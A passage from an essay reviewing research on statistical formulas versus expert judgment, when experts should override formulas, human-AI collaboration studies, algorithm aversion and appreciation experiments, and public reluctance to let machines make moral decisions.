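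Dawes also predicted how well couples got along with a formula that had only two factors, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In a later study of 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated .40 with how happy they said they were, and in a Texas study of 28 couples the correlation was .81. Dawes suspected that the Texas figure was so high because the couples rated their happiness after counting how often they made love and argued. Harford (2026) repeats the warning in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, citing a woman who decided to file for divorce after looking at her totals. The formula may have changed the judgments it was supposed to predict. A formula for moral preferences could have the same effect if people who see its verdict revise their own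 to match.

The weights sometimes matter more. In the psychosis task, equal weights reached only .34 while fitted weights reached .46, so most of the available improvement came from fitting the weights. Poor weighting reduced the judges' accuracy there considerably more than inconsistency did.

### Which way each factor points

Equal and random weights work only if someone knows whether each factor counts for or against. Suppose the correct formula gives the second of two unrelated factors twice the weight of the first. A formula with the same weights but the wrong sign on the second factor makes predictions that correlate −.60 with the correct ones. The factors also need a common scale, or a test score in the hundreds will outweigh a grade average with a maximum of four. Each factor must also affect the prediction in the same direction whatever the other facts of the case are. Dawes counted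 knowledge of these directions among experts' real contributions.

People find it hard to compare things measured in different units. Dawes gives the example of one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Most judges agree that a higher score can make up for lower grades, but few know how many points make up for a given difference in grades. Moral choices often require the same kind of trade, such as between a longer life and a freer one, and people probably make those trades unevenly too. Records of later success can show how to weight an applicant's scores and grades, but no such record shows how much liberty a year of life is worth. Without one, it isn't clear what *G* would measure.

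Some moral considerations meet the condition about direction. Nearly everyone agrees that causing pain counts against an act and that having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it. If a moral problem involved only considerations like these, a crude tally might be a respectable guide. But many moral disputes are about which way a consideration counts, or whether it counts at all. People disagree about whether remorse should shorten a sentence, and changing the weights won't settle that. The direction can also depend on the rest of the case. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, yet many people think a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. An additive formula would get this wrong unless someone had listed cruel pleasure as a separate factor.

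### False beliefs and missing feedback

A model of the judge reproduces whatever the judge believes about the cues. Goldberg quotes a warning about this from Cronbach and Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing. If several judges share a misconception about how informative some fact is, a formula built from their decisions will weight that fact wrongly too. Pooling their decisions doesn't help, because it cancels only the errors on which the judges differ.

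Experience often fails to correct such beliefs. Dawes borrows Einhorn's example of a waiter who thinks certain customers tip badly. He gives them less attention, they leave a smaller tip, and he takes this as proof that he was right. An admissions officer whose chosen students flourish has a similar problem. The programme itself may have made them flourish, and she never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

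Even honest feedback may not help much if it only gives results. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgment improved their performance, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks, experts matched the best weighting no better than novices, though they were more consistent. People also matched it less well when there were more than three cues, with an average *G* of .71 compared with .88 for simpler tasks. This fits the evidence reviewed in *Data integration in legal evaluations* (Faust, 1989) that people often struggle to see patterns among just two or three variables, and that clinicians' belief in their own complex interpretations is largely illusory.

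False beliefs about what matters in ethics could persist for the same reason, and perhaps for longer, because no result ever contradicts them. But opponents can correct people by pointing out that a principle has consequences they reject, or that two of their principles conflict. The waiter gets no such correction unless a colleague argues with him. It is hard to say how much argument improves moral beliefs, since measuring the improvement would require knowing which beliefs were better.

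### Noise and bias

The best-known recent work on inconsistency is *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same, and bias as error in a consistent direction. They had underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' quotes to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

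Noise in this sense is broader than the inconsistency that *Rs* measures. It includes day-to-day changes in one person's judgments and differences between people, such as one underwriter's habit of quoting high. A model fitted to that underwriter would remove the daily changes but keep the habit. Removing both requires a formula or procedure that all the underwriters share.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* relies on a standard result in statistics, that the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose a parole board's risk estimates are on average 10 percentage points too high and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The mean squared error is 100 + 25, or 125. A formula that eliminated the scatter but kept the bias would still have a mean squared error of 100. The book compares noise to the scatter of shots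 on a target seen from behind, where an observer can see how widely the shots are spread without knowing where the bullseye is. This is useful for moral questions, because people can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer, but it also means that an audit of noise can't detect bias.

A common objection is that not all variation is error. Two judges may sentence differently because they hold different but defensible views about punishment, and a rule that forces them to agree has to adopt somebody's view. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein themselves discuss the related worry that fixed rules might prevent moral values from developing. The objection is weak when an underwriter's quotes change with the weather, but stronger when people disagree about moral questions, because disagreement is one of the few signs of a mistake when no outcome is available. If a hospital replaced an ethics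 committee with a formula fitted to its past majority votes, the record would no longer include dissents, which are evidence that some cases were hard.

In the arithmetic, an overestimate also counts as much as an underestimate of the same size. A parole board might reasonably think that holding a harmless man is worse than releasing a dangerous one, or the reverse, and choosing between these views is a value judgment.

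### Judging without outcome records

Goldberg proposed models of judges for situations in which nobody has usable outcome records. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and rarely learns what happened. Researchers can fit a formula to the psychologist's ratings without following up the callers. But to test whether such formulas did better than the judges, Goldberg had to use a task with recorded diagnoses. He reasoned that if models did better than judges on tasks with known answers, they should also do better when the answers are unknown.

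That is a fair inference for the callers, because each of them either did or didn't attempt suicide, and a researcher with enough money could find out which. Dawes considers a harder case, in which a university wants to admit the students who will eventually achieve what he calls professional self-actualization. Nobody has a good definition of it, and even with one, the university would have to wait some 20 years after the students graduated to measure it. He still thinks it very probably goes with intelligence and past accomplishment, so he recommends adding up test scores, grades and letters of reference. This is mechanical prediction without an actuarial basis, and the case for it rests on the success of similar formulas elsewhere and on confidence about the direction of each factor's effect.

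The inference gets weaker as the outcome becomes more a matter of opinion. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a meta-analysis of lens model studies, found that models of judges were more successful where the outcome measure was objective than where it was subjective or a test score. The inference is weaker still for normative questions, which have no outcome measure unless somebody can supply one.

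Choosing whose judgments to model is also hard without outcomes. Goldberg tried to identify the best of his 29 judges without using the diagnoses. A judge's consistency was unrelated to accuracy, and agreement with the group was an unreliable guide. Models of judges who agreed closely with the group were about as accurate as the group, but models of those who differed from it were either much more accurate or much less accurate. Someone building a model of moral judgment would face the same choice, with no diagnoses to check afterwards. They could fit one formula to a strict retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and another to a person who thinks punishment is justified only by the harm it prevents. Both formulas would be perfectly consistent, with an *Rs* of 1.

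## When an expert should override a formula

A clinician can accept that formulas do better on average and still insist that a particular patient is different. Meehl took this claim seriously, and his 1954 book contains what has become the standard example. A sociologist who studies leisure has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. As Recht retells the story, it gives a certain professor a 90 per cent chance of going on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, and it would be absurd to keep predicting that the professor will go. A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

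Researchers have good reason to leave such facts out of a formula. Each is too rare for anyone to estimate its effect, and just ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. But Grove and Meehl concede that if there are a great many different "broken legs", a sizeable share of patients may have at least one, even though each is rare.

### The unique case and the narrower group

Allport's more sweeping claim, that group rates give no information about an individual, fails in the Russian roulette example, and it would not satisfy a patient who asks how often an operation works. But everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, so it can be hard to know which rate to use. Grove and Meehl illustrate this with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. They start from the death rate for white men of 75. A damaged heart valve raises the figure, walking five miles a day and having quit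 smoking lower it, and a thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its own group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree, so his advice doesn't settle how narrow the group should be.

A clinician who calls a patient unique may therefore mean that the patient belongs in a narrower group with a different rate. That is a claim about frequencies, so one can test it with Meehl's count of a clinician's past successes, however the clinician noticed the unusual fact.

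Recht uses decision theory to show how little room this leaves for overriding a formula. Suppose ten prisoners have identical records on every fact in a parole table, and seven of them will stay out of trouble. A board that predicts success for all ten will be right seven times. If it instead picks three at random and predicts that they will fail, it will be right 5.8 times on average. It can beat seven only if it knows something relevant that isn't in the records. So an expert who wants to override a well-made formula needs an outside fact like the broken leg, not just a feeling that the recorded facts should be weighed differently this time.

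### Counting the overrides

For yes-or-no predictions, overriding a formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. If an expert reverses *k* predictions, of which *w* were wrong, she corrects *w* errors and introduces *k* − *w* new ones. The number of correct predictions changes by 2*w* − *k*, which is positive only if *w* is more than half of *k*.

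Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses 20 of its predictions. The formula was right in 13 of those, so she loses 13 correct answers and gains seven, and the total falls to 74.

The formula was wrong in 20 per cent of all cases but in 35 per cent of the ones this expert chose to override, so she was much better than chance at finding its mistakes. She still made the predictions worse, because the formula was right in the other 65 per cent. To break even, she would have had to choose cases in which the formula was wrong half the time, two and a half times its usual error rate. With a formula that is right 95 per cent of the time, she would need cases with ten times the usual error rate. The same skill at spotting errors can therefore justify overriding a poor formula but not a good one.

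The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because the expert may replace one wrong answer with another. It is looser when the mistakes she prevents are worse than the ones she makes.

Grove and Meehl apply this arithmetic to clinicians in general. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall. They aren't, so Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistakes. This inference holds for the studies in which the formula was more accurate. But nearly half the studies were close to ties. In those, the disagreements must have split fairly evenly, so the clinicians' departures did little harm on balance.

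Many of these disagreements were also not real overrides, since a clinician may depart from a formula simply because he weights the same facts badly or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that such errors could hide a small number of good broken-leg overrides, and that forbidding those overrides might then lower accuracy. They suggest teaching clinicians that the formula usually does better and that they should overrule it only for very clear reasons. When they wrote this in 1996, they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

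A broken leg is a very clear reason to override a formula because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows how a cast limits a person's movements. But a parole interviewer who thinks a prisoner has had a change of heart may be wrong both about the change and about how it affects the risk of another crime.

Some moral cases look as clear as the broken-leg case. If a tally of lives saved recommended killing a healthy patient so that his organs could save five others, nearly everyone would reject the recommendation, however well the tally had worked in ordinary cases. But that agreement has not been checked against observation, as the belief that people with broken legs can't walk has been. Practitioners can also share a conviction that is badly wrong. Grove and Meehl cite a 1487 manual for identifying witches, which drew on inquisitors' long experience.

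### Experts who saw the formula's answer

Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe two direct tests of letting experts override a formula in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The first continues Rorer and Goldberg's training experiment, in which thousands of practice judgments had not made anyone as accurate as Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis. Rorer and Goldberg then gave some of the judges, including all the experts, the rule's answer for each patient. The judges knew how accurate the rule was and could follow or ignore it. Most improved a little, but every judge would have done better by always following the rule.

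In the second test, Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A rule derived from earlier cases was right in 83 per cent of new ones. Experienced clinicians were right in 58 per cent on their own and in 75 per cent when they also saw the rule's answer. Inexperienced clinicians went from 63 to 68 per cent. The more the clinicians used the rule, the more they seemed to gain. If the experienced group departed from it in 20 cases out of 100, for example, they must have been right in only six of those 20 to be right in 75 overall.

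If clinicians will make the final decision anyway, a hospital should show them the rule, because seeing it raised their accuracy by 17 points. But they were still eight points less accurate than the rule alone, so a hospital that is free to choose who decides would lose accuracy by letting them override it.

Clinicians often hope that meeting the person will reveal a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. But according to Bishop and Trout in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, people who judge a candidate from a file and an unstructured interview tend to do worse than people who have only the file. The interviews seem to bring in more misleading information than decisive facts.

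Business forecasting offers some support for Grove and Meehl's high threshold. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 study of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, and larger ones tended to improve them. A planner who makes a large change presumably knows something definite, such as that a big customer has just cancelled, while small changes may be little more than tinkering. But size is only a rough sign of a good reason, and a planner who learned that large changes get approved could start making them for bad reasons.

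### People working with AI

Experiments on people working with AI show the same pattern on a larger scale. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

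The average combines two opposite results, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same meta-analysis. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The override condition helps to explain this. A weak adviser is often wrong, so a person can overrule it without being very selective, and someone who is better at the task is probably also better at noticing bad advice. As AI systems improve, the combination will fall short of the AI on more tasks unless people get better at choosing when to overrule it.

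People also fail to overrule AI when they should. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another study, recruiters who had a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Human review gives little protection if people stop checking a machine's work because it is usually reliable.

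*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains how even accurate advice can make decisions worse. On average, extra information never harms a perfectly rational decision-maker, but people may misjudge how much the advice overlaps with what they already know. Suppose a parole interviewer thinks a man is equally likely to fail or succeed. He then sees a string of convictions that raises the odds of failure to three to one, or 75 per cent. An AI also reports 75 per cent, based on the same convictions, so the interviewer has learned nothing new. If he treats the report as an independent warning, he multiplies the odds by three again and gets nine to one, or 90 per cent.

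Researchers have recently looked for ways to use people only where they can help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that an AI alone was right on 68.9 per cent of items and that combining its answers with people's raised this to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. The AI's stated confidence didn't identify those items, because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

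The combination of person and AI also narrowly beat the AI alone on items where the AI had low confidence. People who saw its top two answers were right 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 37.7 per cent for the AI alone and 28.4 per cent for people without help. But their gains came mainly from adopting the AI's correct suggestions and seldom from catching its errors, so they were not much use as a safeguard.

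*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more room for improvement across 3,957 items from six fields that matter for AI safety. The AI was right on 65.3 per cent of them, and human committees working without it were right on a further 12.7 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore reach 78.0 per cent. Pairing people with one of two AI models gave a higher ceiling than pairing the models with each other, so people made different mistakes from the machines. This is a reason to keep consulting people even where they are less accurate.

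None of the methods tested reliably achieved that gain. People who had the AI's assistance corrected fewer of its errors, and schemes for sending some items to people didn't consistently improve accuracy. Calculating the 78 per cent figure required knowing the correct answers. Deciding which items to give to people would be even harder for moral questions, where nobody has an answer key.

### The exceptions of 1989

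Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that a person might do better than a formula when a well-confirmed theory applies to the case, when a rare event makes the formula irrelevant, or when the evidence forms a complex pattern that a simple formula would miss. They also listed tasks that people then did clearly better than computers, such as translating and recognising faces.

The exception for theory seldom helps a clinician. Predicting from a theory requires a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to the facts it mentions, and accurate ways of measuring them. Astronomers have all of these, and Grove and Meehl thought that no social science had any. Where such a theory exists, a computer can usually do the calculation, so the exception is more a reason to use theory instead of statistics than a reason to rely on a person's judgment.

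Software now routinely translates text and recognizes faces, so neither is still a safe example of a task that needs human judgment. Complexity was never a good reason to prefer intuition. Grove and Meehl imagine a supermarket that charges by a strange formula involving the logarithm of the vegetable prices. Its customers would have even more reason than ordinary shoppers to want a machine to work out the bill.

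A points table can't account for a rare event such as a broken leg unless somebody has added it to the list, but a language model can if it reads a note about the cast. Much of what used to count as outside information is now available to the machine. People still have an advantage when they know something that nobody has written down, as a nurse might after seeing the patient that morning, but that advantage may disappear once she types up her notes.

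### Dawes's ethical argument

Dawes thought ignoring a better rule was morally wrong as well as inaccurate. In his 1979 paper on improper linear models, he called it unethical conceit for an admissions committee to think that ten minutes with a file or half an hour with the applicant would improve on grades and test scores. Exceptions also troubled him, because a committee that admits someone with a low score for a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

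In *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work* (2005), Dawes argued that a clinician who relies on intuition when a better rule exists is doing wrong. He gave two possible reasons. Professionals may owe their clients the best predictions available, or they may simply have a duty not to attempt what they can't do. Confidence that one "can do better" is no excuse without evidence, and anyone who wants to change the rule should test the change as strictly as the original. In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules* (2002), Dawes also rejected the compromise of using the rule to educate one's intuition, arguing that professionals should leave the prediction entirely to a well-validated rule if it predicts better than they do.

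Leli and Filskov's results support him on this point, since their clinicians did better with the rule's help than without it, but still worse than the rule alone. Even Holt granted in 1986 that clinicians who think they can predict anything better than a suitable computer program are foolish and sometimes unethical. Others object that formulas treat people as objects. Grove and Meehl answer that a clinician who picks the less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the clinician's own comfort.

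The best reply to Dawes is that people may be owed more than an accurate prediction. This reply is fairly weak for a patient who wants the right diagnosis, but much stronger in a courtroom. *Ethics of Generalization* (2005), a blog post, quotes an account of sentencing in Virginia, where from 2002 the state encouraged judges to consider a short list of risk factors for nonviolent offenders. A young, jobless man convicted of shoplifting was more likely to get a prison recommendation than a middle-aged woman with a job. No matter how accurate the forecast was, he could still object to going to prison partly for being young, male and out of work.

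Dawes could respond that judges who sentence by intuition probably hold the same facts against the man without admitting it. That seems right, so the objection doesn't support intuitive prediction, but it does show that someone has to decide what a prediction may take into account and how far it should determine what happens to a person. Recht makes the related point that the statistical method is almost bound to win once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average accuracy, but that agreeing to this standard is a choice. A court could accept all of Dawes's evidence and still forbid a sentencing rule to count unemployment, knowing that this would make the rule's forecasts less accurate.

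## Why people distrust algorithms that outperform them

The second step of the argument is that experts don't notice how well formulas do, so they stay confident in their own judgment and don't use the formulas. In a classic 1965 experiment, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and said how sure they were. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, but their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent, when guessing would have scored 20.

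Practice often fails to correct this, for the same reasons it fails to correct the admissions officer, who never sees how the applicants she rejected would have done, and the waiter, whose predictions help bring about the outcomes he expects. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, add that it can take years to learn whether some financial and political forecasts were right.

Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A clinician who relies on memory will probably overrate his record in the same way, so the count that Meehl proposed would have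 to use forecasts written down in advance.

Overconfidence doesn't fully explain why people avoid formulas, because people can overrate their own forecasts and still expect the formula's to be better.

### Five experiments on algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* means choosing a human judge over an algorithm that has proved more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and tested one explanation, that people lose confidence in an algorithm after they see it make mistakes.

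In their first study, the researchers asked people in a university laboratory to act as business school admissions officers. The participants read real applicants' files, with details such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how each applicant had ranked among classmates. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

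Participants were randomly assigned to one of four conditions. The control group saw no forecasts beforehand. The human group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. The model group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, along with the true answers. The model-and-human group made practice forecasts and saw the model's beside them. Everyone then had ten new applicants to forecast, with a dollar for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten.

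The other four studies varied this design:

| Study | Participants | What they forecast | Alternative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Business students' success | Own forecasts |
| 2 | 206 | Business students' success | Own forecasts |
| 3a | 410 | US states' rank by airline passengers | Own forecasts |
| 3b | 1,036 | US states' rank by airline passengers | Own forecasts |
| 4 | 354 | Business students' success | Another participant's forecasts |

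Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human condition and compared three payment rules. Study 3b repeated 3a with a larger sample.

The model was more accurate than the participants in every study. In the business school task, its forecasts correlated .53 with the outcomes, compared with .16 for theirs. In the airline task, the correlations were .92 and .69. In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

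In all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, seeing the model perform made them less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people in the model-and-human condition saw the model do better than the human forecaster, yet people in that condition were among the least likely to choose it. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference in Study 3a could have been due to chance.

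The participants' confidence ratings help explain the choice. People who hadn't seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies, but seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves. After seeing the model perform, people trusted the model and the human about equally, and most of those with equal confidence in both bet on the human.

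Feedback did correct some of participants' more specific beliefs. In Study 3b, people with no practice expected to get about 17 of the 50 states' ranks exactly right, but the true figure was about two. People who had practised expected eight or nine, which was still roughly four times too many, even after ten rounds of the kind of immediate and unambiguous feedback that few parole boards ever get.

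### Why the model's mistakes count for more

One old explanation of algorithm aversion is that people accept that a formula is more accurate on average but think only a person can be exactly right. The experiments fit this explanation poorly, because participants in every condition of Study 3b thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among those who thought so, 63 per cent of people who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Most people in both groups still bet on the model, so aversion was far from universal.

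Participants did credit people with other advantages, such as learning from mistakes, improving with practice and spotting underrated candidates. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in a series of preregistered studies that people tend to assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Someone who believes this could sensibly forgive a person's error but not an algorithm's, because they would expect only the person to improve.

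Dietvorst later revived part of the older explanation in research with Soaham Bharti, summarised by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. They found that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two than about the difference between errors of 10 and 12. People with this attitude will prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one with the same average error, because the erratic one is more often nearly perfect. As the task became less predictable, participants grew more likely to choose their own predictions, even though the algorithm followed the best possible strategy. This gamble would make sense if an exact answer brought a large reward, but in one experiment people paid extra for a better chance of perfection even when their expected earnings were the same.

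*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) found that people were more likely to avoid an algorithm after errors that a non-expert can confidently recognise than after equally large errors that are harder to spot. In the two experiments that tested it, people avoided another person after a blatant mistake in much the same way. The researchers also repeated an influential earlier study and found that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there. Part of what looks like a prejudice against machines may therefore be a general and fairly sensible habit of avoiding any adviser who gets easy things wrong, though this habit leads to worse decisions when the adviser is better overall.

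### Keeping some control

In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own. The paper treats this result cautiously because it compares people in two separate experiments, but suggests that people may resist an algorithm more when it would replace them.

Logg and colleagues later tested this within one experiment, using the airline task and people who had not seen the algorithm perform. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but rated their own estimate above the other participant's. The difference seems to arise more because people overrate themselves than because they think poorly of algorithms.

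People also object less to an algorithm when they can change its recommendations. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had done on a mathematics test. They told everyone that a model was available and was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, 76 per cent chose it, and when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts, 73 per cent did.

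Participants who could adjust each forecast by up to ten points moved it by less than five on average. They made smaller errors and earned more than people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, mainly because more of them used the model. In a later experiment in the same series, the amount of adjustment allowed made no difference to how many people chose the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the basic design with a model whose reasoning participants could inspect. The option to adjust forecasts again reduced aversion, but the effect of seeing the reasoning was too small to be clear.

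These results suggest that doubt about accuracy does not fully explain algorithm aversion. The model was equally accurate in every condition, and participants knew its average error, but their willingness to use it more than doubled when they could intervene. People may be satisfied with control that hardly changes the outcome, so their satisfaction with human oversight is poor evidence that it catches errors.

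### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found that people favored algorithmic advice when they had not yet seen the algorithm fail. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured the weight each person put on the advice by dividing the change in the estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and revises the guess to 153 has moved halfway, giving the advice a weight of 0.5.

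Logg and colleagues gave all participants the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. The algorithm also had more influence when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%), and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues call this *algorithm appreciation*. They also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a judgment and decision making society, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers predicted that people would prefer human advice.

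The two sets of experiments are compatible. Participants in Dietvorst's control conditions, who hadn't seen either forecaster's performance, preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. The aversion appeared mostly among participants who had seen the model make mistakes.

People can also prefer an algorithm and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. Participants should have given one person's advice about as much weight as their own guess, or 0.5, but they gave it 0.24. They should have given the average of 314 guesses almost full weight, but they gave it only 0.34. The algorithm's advice therefore got more weight than the person's, but the shortfall was also larger.

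### Whether experts are worse

Most of these participants were students and online workers, but step 2 is about experts. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the online workers were more accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic, because they took it into account.

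Three forecasts are too few to rank anyone's accuracy reliably, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they also cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom either did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight.

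The national security professionals resisted advice in general, so their behaviour is better evidence of trust in their own judgment than of hostility to machines. It is still the behaviour step 2 describes. Some experts may instead avoid formulas for fear of criticism, since studies have found that people judge a professional more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a colleague. A doctor who ignores a formula for that reason may know that it is more accurate.

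Recent reviews suggest that the general public is less averse to algorithms than psychologists long assumed. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from more than 76,000 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations. The gap was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence.

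MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, which covered 163 studies and 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the task didn't require attention to an individual's circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. They were more resistant to it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. This resistance closely resembles clinicians' old complaint that a formula can't understand a unique patient, which turned out in Meehl's comparisons to be a poor reason for ignoring the formula.

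High stakes may also increase resistance to algorithms. *When it really matters* (2026) found in a laboratory experiment that when a decision was especially important, people became less willing to use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert. If people want accuracy, they should be more willing to use the algorithm in these cases, because they lose the most by choosing the worse forecaster when the stakes are highest.

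### Machines making moral decisions

People are more consistently reluctant to hand moral decisions to machines. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of choices in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked machines making these choices, even when the outcome was good. Their dislike was associated with a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray connect this to the role of emotion in morality, which many people think requires a complete human mind. In the last three studies, Bigman and Gray tried to make machines more acceptable by limiting them to advice, or by making them seem more expert or more capable of feeling. Some of these changes helped, but none removed the reluctance entirely.

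People may instead object to how they think an algorithm would decide. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms to be more likely than human decision-makers to maximise some measured outcome. People object to this strategy when moral values conflict, and so disapprove of the algorithm. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Many people would expect an algorithm to give it to the patient who would gain more years of life, and some of them would think it fairer to treat the one who has waited longer. They could object to the algorithm while agreeing that it predicts survival better than any doctor.

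Chicago Booth suggests that organisations consider giving a human the final say on decisions with a clear moral impact, so that the decisions feel more acceptable. But in the experiments on adjustable forecasts, people readily accepted a process that gave them a small say, so acceptance doesn't show that the human is improving the decisions.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett studied moral advice in four experiments with 2,604 participants. Participants expected AI advisers to be utilitarian, that is, to recommend whichever act produces the most benefit overall, even at some individual's expense. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, but they also trusted AI advisers less than human ones in general. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with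 a person.

People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans in moral matters. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, apparently because they thought the algorithm less likely to have a prejudiced motive. Believing that a machine has no human mind therefore seems to make people less willing to let it decide, but also less inclined to blame it when it decides badly.

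### Whether this is the same mistake

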